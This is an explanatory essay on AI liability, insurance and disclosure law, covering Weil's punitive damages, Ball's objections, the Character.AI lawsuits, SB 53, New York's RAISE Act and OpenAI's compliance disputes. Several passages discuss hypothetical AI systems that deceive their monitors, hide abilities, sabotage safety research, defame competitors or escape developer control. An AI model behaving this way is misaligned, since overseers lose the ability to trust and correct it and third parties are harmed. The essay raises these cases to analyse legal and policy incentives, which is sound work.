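Weil warns that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the developer with a 20 per cent chance of owing $5 billion for a small accident could buy a $100 million filter that cuts that chance to 2 per cent but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The filter would save the developer $900 million in expected damages. Delaying the release for six months to study the model would halve both risks, but it would cost $600 million and save the developer only $500 million in expected damages. The developer therefore buys the filter and releases the model on time. The public still faces $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm, with fewer small accidents to warn of it.

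Weil would award large punitive damages only for accidents whose prevention would also have made the catastrophe less likely. If the filter stops clumsy fraud but not skilful deception, a court should add little in punitive damages for fraud and a lot when a system has deceived the people monitoring it. This works if such accidents happen often enough and juries can distinguish them from other accidents. Weil acknowledges that a more capable version of his clinical-trial system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. A developer could train away all the deception it detected and still have a system that deceived it in ways it couldn't detect.

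Weil says there is no strong reason to expect these problems, but there is no strong reason to rule them out either, because nobody has counted AI near misses and compared them with catastrophes. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil thinks governments might need a backstop such as FDA-style approval, which is the policy most sceptics want liability to replace.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of negligence suits could discourage AI developers from investigating or recording dangers, because future plaintiffs could use the records. Such records matter less under strict liability, because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Weil's punitive damages would make them important again, because a company's own risk estimates would be the obvious evidence of how large a catastrophe it risked.

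Private settlements are a related problem for Hanson. He later added that most of the extra damages should go to a wider group rather than to the victims. Suppose a victim would get $10 million out of a $540 million award. The developer could offer $50 million to settle quietly, and both would be better off. The wider group would get nothing, and other developers might never learn about the near miss.

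### Sceptics who distrust lawsuits

Dean Ball accepts liability for a developer's own misconduct. He thinks a company should pay if a model it is testing escapes and begins to scam people. But he opposes holding developers responsible for everything customers do with a general-purpose model. In Hyperdimensional he compares AI with railways, electricity and the internet, whose providers American law has mostly protected from suits over misuse by customers.

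Ball imagines a struggling business that buys an AI sales agent from a start-up, which built it on a frontier developer's model. The managers tell the agent to be more aggressive, and it defames some competitors. The managers, the start-up and the developer might each deserve some of the blame, and dividing it would take an expensive trial. Ball expects the victims to sue the developer because it has the most money. Investors who fund lawsuits in return for part of the damages can make such cases longer and more expensive, and in most places they don't have to disclose who they are.

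He also objects that a ruling in such a case would become policy for the whole industry without a vote. Jurors would see the injured person but not the many people who each benefit a little from AI. Officials at the FDA face a similar imbalance, so a sceptic who expects regulators to be too cautious should expect the same of juries.

Research on medical implants supports Ball's worry about suppliers. Vitek, a small maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt around 1990, and its patients sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, compares patents from before and after these events and finds a large fall in innovation among implant makers. But implants were a tiny part of DuPont's sales, so it lost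 little by leaving. Frontier developers depend on their customers and would probably be slower to turn them away, except perhaps in fields like medicine where they expect many lawsuits.

Weil replies that strict liability discourages a product only when its risks exceed its benefits. This is true if the developer earns all the benefits. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to the public and does $3 billion of expected harm, but the developer can earn only $2 billion from it. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it will not release the model, even though the benefits far exceed the harm. Weil would solve this by subsidising the benefits instead of waiving liability for the harm, so his scheme needs a government that can choose its subsidies well.

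As an alternative, Ball suggested in another Hyperdimensional essay that AI systems could negotiate contracts between developers and business customers that set out who pays when something goes wrong. He said this would probably not cover catastrophes. One of his readers pointed out a more basic gap, that a bystander has no contract with the developer. When a careless developer injures a bystander, one of them has to bear the loss, and the developer is better placed to prevent it. The reader added that high legal costs probably hurt victims more than AI companies.

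Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws. According to Weil, Frazier argued that differing state liability rules would slow innovation and burden small developers, and that judges lacked the expertise to apply them consistently. Weil answered that strict liability sets no rules for a company to comply with, so the company has the same incentive everywhere to make its systems safe. But the size of awards would still vary, because many states cap punitive damages and Nebraska forbids them. Weil concedes that there is a case for a federal liability law.

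Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to choose. They see lawsuits as a supplement that fills gaps until proper rules exist and reinforces the rules afterwards. They think courts are harder to capture than an agency, because companies would have to influence many judges in many states. But cases take years, and someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. A reckless company may also sincerely believe that its model is safe, so it doesn't expect to be sued and the threat of damages won't slow it down. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which would make the company persuade a more cautious insurer that the model is safe.

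### Whether lawsuits make firms more careful

Ball cites empirical evidence that liability only weakly encourages companies to guard against very unlikely disasters, but he doesn't name a study. Economists have learned more about harms that happen often enough to measure.

Pat Akey and Ian Appel found evidence in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that the threat of liability had made companies pollute less. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up pollution by their subsidiaries. The ruling changed the law for some subsidiaries more than for others, so Akey and Appel could compare the two groups before and after. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent among subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, apparently because the companies invested less in pollution control.

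Some firms avoid liability by moving dangerous work to small companies with few assets, which can go bankrupt if the victims sue. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries that exposed workers to different levels of hazard. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. Only very rich companies can train frontier models, but they could leave the riskiest uses to small customers, and a court would then have to trace the harm back to the developer.

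The medical evidence is mixed on whether liability improves safety. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that patient safety gradually worsened in the hospitals of five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, compared with hospitals in other states. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared American service members on active duty, who can't sue over their treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who can. Hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. So the threat of a lawsuit sometimes prevents injuries, but it can also lead to unnecessary tests. An AI developer might likewise spend money on paperwork that helps its defence in court but doesn't make its systems safer.

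Making manufacturers pay for accidents can make users careless. A 1994 law ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (not the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok) found that a plane's chance of an accident fell once it passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots became more careful. Pilots can do a lot to prevent crashes, and a hospital or bank can do a lot to prevent harm from an AI agent by deciding how much to trust it. The people an engineered virus might kill have no comparable way to protect themselves, so this finding is a poor reason to protect developers from suits by bystanders.

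Overall, firms respond to liability, usually by modest amounts and sometimes in unhelpful ways. But all these companies faced harms they could expect to happen and be sued for. An AI developer has much less reason to respond if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and knows it would not survive to pay for one.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that the company said the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the families' claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. According to the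 law firm Wisner Baum, the judge treated the app as a product, which allowed product-liability claims.

No court made a final ruling on those questions. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed in principle to settle several suits without disclosing the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. An American Enterprise Institute article lists unresolved questions, including whether chatbots are products and whether their output counts as protected speech. If the output is protected, most such lawsuits would fail. After fifteen months of litigation, other developers had a strong hint about the law but no binding rule.

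The suits seem to have made the company more careful. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. The restriction on minors came roughly a year after Garcia sued. By then senators, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission were also pressing chatbot companies, and California had just passed a law on the subject, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to the lawsuits alone.

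Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and named legal costs as one cause, but its finances would have put it in serious trouble even without any lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures showing that the company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It was still losing $8–9 million a month in August 2026.

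The bankruptcy is also an example of the judgment-proof problem. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, but it now reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and its debts were more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves the plaintiffs to share what remains with its other creditors. At least one more suit was under way, which Gibbs Mura had filed in August (*Character.AI Lawsuits for Child and Teen Harm*). Punitive damages of $5 billion would have made no difference, because the company could not have paid them.

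Google could pay, which helps to explain why the families sued it as well. Ball would recognise this as pursuing the richest defendant. But the judge thought the claims against Google were plausible enough to proceed, and without Google the victims might have had to seek compensation from a company that was running out of money.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful business practices in general terms. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and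 letting AI systems improve themselves, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the groups sued.

The groups say they had to divert money from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. They can sue under this law only if they have suffered a loss of this kind, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023. They will find it much harder to persuade a judge that building advanced AI is already illegal.

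Hanson and Weil would let a developer release a model and pay if it does harm, whereas the plaintiffs in this suit want an order that forbids the activity in advance, which would be stricter than most licensing bills. If they won, one judge would impose a precautionary rule on five of the world's leading AI companies without an agency, a vote or a public comment period. Sceptics who prefer courts to regulators because courts act only after harm has occurred can't assume that judges will stay within that limit.

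A judge would at least have to publish reasons and hear both sides, and the companies could appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections before Commerce Secretary Lutnick's export order in June. Lobbyists have less access to a judge than to an agency, although companies can still ask legislators to change the law. But the judge would have no advantage over regulators in knowledge here. Weil expects juries to judge risk better than regulators because juries have seen a particular system fail, whereas this judge would have to predict what future models might do.

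The complaint cites the executives' own warnings as evidence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Ball had imagined a lawyer using a company's published safety plan against it in a similar way. Even if the suit fails, other executives may say less about the dangers they see, and safety advocates and insurers would lose some of the information they most need.

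## Insurance and its limits

A developer that might have to pay for harm can buy insurance, and many sceptics of AI regulation hope that insurers would do much of a regulator's work. An insurer earns more when its clients have fewer accidents, so it has a reason to inspect them, charge the dangerous ones more and turn away any that ignore basic precautions. Unlike a regulator, it loses its own money if it misjudges a company.

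Insurers have sometimes done this well. In 1894, when electricity was a new cause of fires, they founded Underwriters Laboratories to set safety standards for electrical equipment. Insurers came to use its mark to judge whether a product was insurable, and governments later wrote the mark into law.

But insurance also gives companies less reason to be careful, because somebody else will pay for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm mainly in the case of rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since customers already punish a company whose products keep failing them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance,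 though the company did not fund the article.

### Liability first, then compulsion

A company buys liability insurance to cover what it may owe people it harms. If the law does not make it liable, it has no reason to buy insurance, and an insurer that sold it a policy would have no reason to inspect the company. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold made this point in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a state policy paper that had treated insurance as a substitute for liability. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's SB 53, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, does not focus on making AI companies liable for harm.

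An insurer's incentive to improve safety also depends on the kind of liability. In a negligence case, the court usually compares the defendant with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could therefore lose money by inventing a better safety test, because every client that skipped the test would look careless. Under strict liability, the client pays whether or not it was careless, so the insurer gains from any test that prevents accidents.

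Even with a good liability rule, the companies that most need insurance may not buy it, because they have few assets to lose or because they underestimate the danger. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives these as reasons to make insurance compulsory.

In the 2025 article, Trout would apply the requirement only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, and could not buy it from its own subsidiary. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but that supply would probably fail much beyond $500 million. The government would therefore have to push the developers into forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or force insurers to set up a joint pool. Trout expects either one to be a monopoly,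 and thinks a monopoly would invest more in safety because no rival could copy its work for free.

A public-choice economist should find this alarming, because if developers need cover to operate and only one body sells it, that body decides who may develop frontier AI. If the body is a mutual, the established developers would make that decision and could keep out a new competitor by calling it unsafe. Trout suggests regulating premiums to prevent abuse, but that requires officials who can tell a fair premium from an unfair one.

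### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that it came from ordinary policies that neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. The insurers had charged nothing for this risk and were not checking how their clients managed it. AIUC led the work, with contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several large insurers. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry considered the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

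Many insurers responded by excluding AI risks from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced a form that excludes injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general business policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed exclusions of their own, and state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such forms by July. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and found no replacement product from insurers operating under ordinary state licences.

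Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, said that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A company that loses its cover for AI has to bear those losses itself, which may make it more careful, but its insurer no longer has a reason to inspect its use of AI.

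A few insurers sell cover for AI, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate policy. The separate policies cover risks such as false statements by a chatbot, leaked data and copyright claims, with limits of up to $50 million.

AIUC combines insurance with auditing and certification. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including an Anthropic co-founder. AIUC has written a safety standard with about 50 requirements for AI agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes AIUC's first policy for an agent. The policy, which traditional insurers back, covers the voice-AI company ElevenLabs for leaked data and for financial losses from false statements.

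Dean Ball disclosed in a February 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional that he advised AIUC and held "a small equity position" in it. In the same essay, he suggested that an insurer could cover a frontier developer on condition that the developer passed outside verification. He held similar views about private governance before AIUC launched, but he stands to gain if governments leave more AI oversight to insurers.

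The new policies mostly cover businesses that use AI, and they may put little pressure on frontier developers. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business use, so one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of clients at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such failures for now. A bank's insurer, for example, would then check how the bank supervises its AI agent but would have no financial stake in the safety of the underlying model.

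### The nuclear precedent

When the United States opened nuclear power to private companies, electricity companies refused to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not offer enough. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what a reactor's operator can owe after an accident. Ordinary insurers pay about the first $500 million. The owners of all the country's reactors then share the next layer of damages, which Trout and colleagues put at about $13 billion. An inflation adjustment in 2023 raised it to around $15 billion. The government is expected to deal with anything beyond that.

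Critics call the limit a subsidy, because operators do not pay for the harm above it. Trout and colleagues reply that the government has made a modest profit from the scheme. But that profit does not rule out a subsidy, because even underpriced cover against a rare disaster is profitable until the disaster happens.

The size of the subsidy depends on a probability that is very hard to measure. Suppose an accident could do $100 billion of harm and the first two layers would pay $15.5 billion. If the yearly chance of such an accident at one reactor is one in a million, relief from liability for the other $84.5 billion is worth about $85,000 a year to the reactor's owner. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth about $8.5 million.

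The private part of the scheme looks much more like the sceptics' ideal. The insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge where it finds problems. Trout reports that the pool's ratings agree fairly well with those of the government regulator and the industry's safety institute. The institute once sent a utility's board the warnings that the utility's managers had ignored, and the chief executive lost his job.

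The insurers may also have judged the danger better than the government. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government report in 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a later review of accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. However, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, so the insurers may have done better only because they had seen an accident that the government's experts had not.

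Every American reactor needs a government licence and undergoes government inspections, so the nuclear record can't show that insurers alone would keep an industry safe. The insurers have also remained cautious about how much they will risk, and the most they will cover has hardly grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

### Whether cyber insurers made their clients safer

Insurance against hacking is the closest comparison to AI insurance, because in both cases the technology changes quickly and one flaw can affect thousands of companies. According to Tech Policy Press, insurers' nervousness in the 2010s helped to normalize multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. Insurers did make it a condition of cover, but companies could also see the attacks getting worse, and some would have adopted it anyway.

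Cyber insurance has usually been profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums that year. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion on its property insurance, so cyber insurers avoided a large part of the losses. Their payouts jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the sudden move to working from home, and they raised prices sharply.

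Insurers profit when they charge enough, whether or not their clients become safer. An insurer that collects $100 and pays out $32 does equally well whether its clients improved their security or its policy excluded the worst attacks, and cyber policies do exclude or limit many catastrophes. To show that insurance prevented break-ins, researchers would have to compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones. Neither the profit figures nor the story about authentication provides that comparison.

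Schwarcz and Wolff are sceptical partly because insurers find it hard to tell how well a particular company protects itself. By Trout's account of their work, premiums depend heavily on easily checked facts, such as a client's size and industry, so a company that improves its security may save little. Trout replies that premiums that rise with a company's size at least discourage it from expanding too fast, and that an insurer can require a precaution without knowing exactly what it is worth.

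Trout and colleagues acknowledge that fear of negligence suits has also kept useful information hidden in this business. After a break-in, lawyers may keep the investigators' findings secret, so other companies never learn what went wrong.

### When the loss is larger than the cover

An insurer sets its premium according to the losses it might have to pay. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, the premium reflects at most 1 per cent of the loss. If the yearly chance of the disaster is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million.

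Suppose a $15 million precaution would halve the chance. It would reduce the public's expected harm by $50 million a year but save the insurer only half a million, so the insurer wouldn't offer much of a discount. A developer with $20 billion of its own at stake would save another $10 million, but together these savings are still less than the precaution costs. The policy raises the share of the disaster that the developer takes into account from 20 per cent to 21.

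The table shows the share of a loss that different amounts of insurance would cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States, so the last column roughly applies to an engineered pandemic as harmful as Covid-19.

| Limit of the policy | Share of a $100 billion loss | Share of a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, the highest for new AI policies | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
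| $1 billion | 1% | 0.01% |
| $2 billion, Trout's suggested requirement | 2% | 0.02% |
| $20 billion, roughly the most a company can buy | 20% | 0.2% |

Insurance therefore does little to correct a rich developer's financial incentives. Trout largely agrees, and expects most of the benefit of insurance to come in other ways. An insurer might charge an overconfident founder now for a danger that seemed remote, or pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. That is plausible, but it depends on the insurer putting far more effort into preventing a catastrophe than the $2 billion it stands to lose would justify.

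Extinction limits insurance more severely. Nobody would survive to make a claim, so an insurer that covered extinction would never have to pay, and the policy would give it no financial reason to prevent extinction. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure this risk. They hope that preventing smaller disasters would also make extinction less likely, and Weil's punitive damages depend on the same uncertain hope.

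### Who would set the price of the remaining risk

A developer's insurer could raise money from investors by issuing catastrophe bonds. It might borrow $1 billion on the condition that it keeps the money if a specified AI disaster happens. Investors who think the disaster has a 2 per cent chance each year will want at least $20 million a year on top of ordinary interest. If a worrying test result raises their estimate to 4 per cent, they will want at least $40 million a year for the next bond. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Weil co-wrote, argues that such bonds could push developers towards tougher safety standards.

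These bonds leave less to officials than the other proposed remedies do, because investors set the price. But developers have little reason to pay it unless a law requires them to, and legislators must then decide how much cover is enough and which disasters count. Trout and colleagues also point out that investors know far less about the models than developers do, and that such bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover. The bonds also wouldn't price the risk of extinction, because investors who expect to die whether or not they buy them wouldn't demand a higher return for that risk.

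Another proposal, in a Lawfare article, suggests that when one frontier developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the others should cover the rest. Each would owe a share based on a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another. But a company with large models and low revenue would lobby whoever writes the formula for different weights than a company with small models and high revenue would.

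A government could instead promise to pay for losses above a limit, as some do for nuclear accidents. The US government did something similar after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices. Chicago's O'Hare airport, for example, paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Supporters argue that taxpayers would have to help after a huge AI disaster anyway, so the government should get something in return beforehand. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, compulsory disclosure and fees.

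In effect, officials would be regulating AI through the terms of an insurance contract. The fees would also be an obvious target for rent-seeking. The old government fees for nuclear cover depended only on how much power a plant could produce, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one.

Only a charge collected in advance could make developers pay for the risk of extinction. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on how likely experts think various disasters are, with the money going towards safety research. A survey would ask government scientists, independent researchers and the developers themselves. To discourage lying, respondents would earn more when their answer was more common than the group had predicted. In theory, they then do best by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to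 do the same.

If the experts put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, the fee would be $1 billion; at one in 100,000, it would be $100 million. A developer could therefore save $900 million by getting more optimistic people onto the panel. Officials would choose the experts, write the questions, decide how bad each disaster would be and set the size of training run at which the fee applies. They would have no power to forbid a model, which should reassure Ball and Tabarrok a little. But a high enough fee would stop a training run just as refusing a licence would, and it would depend on the same kind of official judgement that sceptics hoped insurance would replace.

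## Disclosure laws in operation

Many sceptics who oppose licensing accept laws that make AI developers publish what they know about the dangers of their models. A licensing agency has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Under a disclosure law, officials mostly check that a company has published the right documents, so they need less expertise and have fewer favours to hand out. Courts can use the documents in lawsuits, insurers in setting premiums, and voters in judging whether they want stricter rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, who would accept far more government control than the sceptics, named public reporting as his minimum demand.

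Disclosures about catastrophic risk are less useful to businesses that buy AI than disclosures about error rates. A bank will compare how often two models make mistakes, because it pays for the mistakes. If one model also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic, the bank gains almost nothing by switching, since its purchase barely changes the danger to itself or anyone else. Disclosure therefore has to reduce this kind of risk mainly through courts, officials and public opinion.

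### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computational operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those covered companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it gives a reason. It may change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

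The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The danger must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law therefore covers loss of control, which many legislators regarded as science fiction a few years earlier.

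SB 53 requires less disclosure about models that a company uses only internally. The public report is due when the company makes a model available to others. Before then, a large developer only has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries are confidential. The public therefore doesn't get the view of companies' internal systems that Kokotajlo wanted. This gap matters more as AI does more AI research, because a company might then spend months using its most capable model to improve the model's successor before anyone outside had heard of the first model.

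Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model, or a loss of control that falls short of catastrophe, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

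Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Smaller companies with frontier models also have to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. It also bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on AI risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation.

### New York's RAISE Act and Ball's draft

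New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", required a yearly outside audit, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The amended version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped the ban and the audit, cut the fines by 90%, and copied most of California's SB 53. It also dropped the special protection for whistleblowers, which California kept.

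New York went further than California in a few ways. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, whereas a Californian framework need only describe the company's approach. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay the office's running costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration.

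The registration requirement looks a little like a licence, but the form covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, not whether the model is safe. A sceptic may worry more about the office's power to write new rules. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Such a rule would go well beyond disclosure, and officials would have to decide what counts as an adequate switch.

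Dean Ball drafted a federal alternative, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would apply to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, which avoids a compute threshold that better training methods could make obsolete. These companies would have to publish a safety framework with criteria for stopping the training or release of a model. Developers would also have to publish a document explaining how they want their models to behave if they have at least 25 million monthly users and minors might use their products, or if they make language models mainly for children.

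In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for three years in four areas: algorithmic pricing, discrimination, mental health and disclosure. The ban on disclosure rules covers safety assessments, so it would probably suspend much of SB 53. The federal disclosure duties would continue after the three years. The exchange is less even in the other areas, since the draft has no rules of its own on pricing or discrimination. However, states could still regulate the businesses that use AI.

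| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not law |
| Main test for the strictest duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | $1 billion of AI research spending in three years |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | As the company's framework promises, subject to other laws |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries to the state | Framework sets a schedule for publishing assessments |
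| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Penalties under federal consumer law |

The sceptic's draft is stricter than either state law on two points. It provides for public assessments of internal use, which is closer to what Kokotajlo wants. It also counts the theft of an unreleased model, or a model's first crossing of one of the company's own danger thresholds, as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. However, unlike SB 53, the draft's section on safety frameworks does not expressly require a company to follow its framework. If a company broke its published promises, the Federal Trade Commission would probably have to argue that the company had deceived the public.

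Federal preemption could still invalidate both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Cooley advised companies to keep complying unless Congress or the courts acted. States have continued to add rules. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

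### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company had voluntarily published its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, for more than two years, but SB 53 now legally required it to follow that policy. In the accompanying report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated a model as "High" risk for cybersecurity for the first time, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable.

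Within a day the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The policy called for extra safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to catch any that deceived their developers, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the policy but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the policy as requiring the safeguards only if the model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to act on its own over long periods.

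A court could have settled what the policy meant, but only the attorney general could have sued OpenAI. Ball complained in Hyperdimensional that people were instead arguing about it online, with no institution that both sides trusted. He declined to say who was right because he was advising an organisation writing a report on how to implement SB 53.

OpenAI's caution exposed it to the accusation. If it had waited for definitive evidence before calling the model high-risk, the promise about safeguards would not have applied, and the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case. Companies may conclude from this that they should be slower to admit a danger.

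### Missing scores and an escaped model

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company then published reports on GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that did not give any tiers.

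The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the new document only explained how its practices fitted the law. That defence is reasonable on hacking risk, for which Astra received the older framework's highest rating. It is weaker on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess.

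This dispute needs little interpretation, unlike the February argument, because anyone can check that the report on Astra has no loss-of-control tier. A court might still accept that OpenAI met its promise in another way. All these accusations come from one campaign group and concern one company, so they don't show how well developers comply in general.

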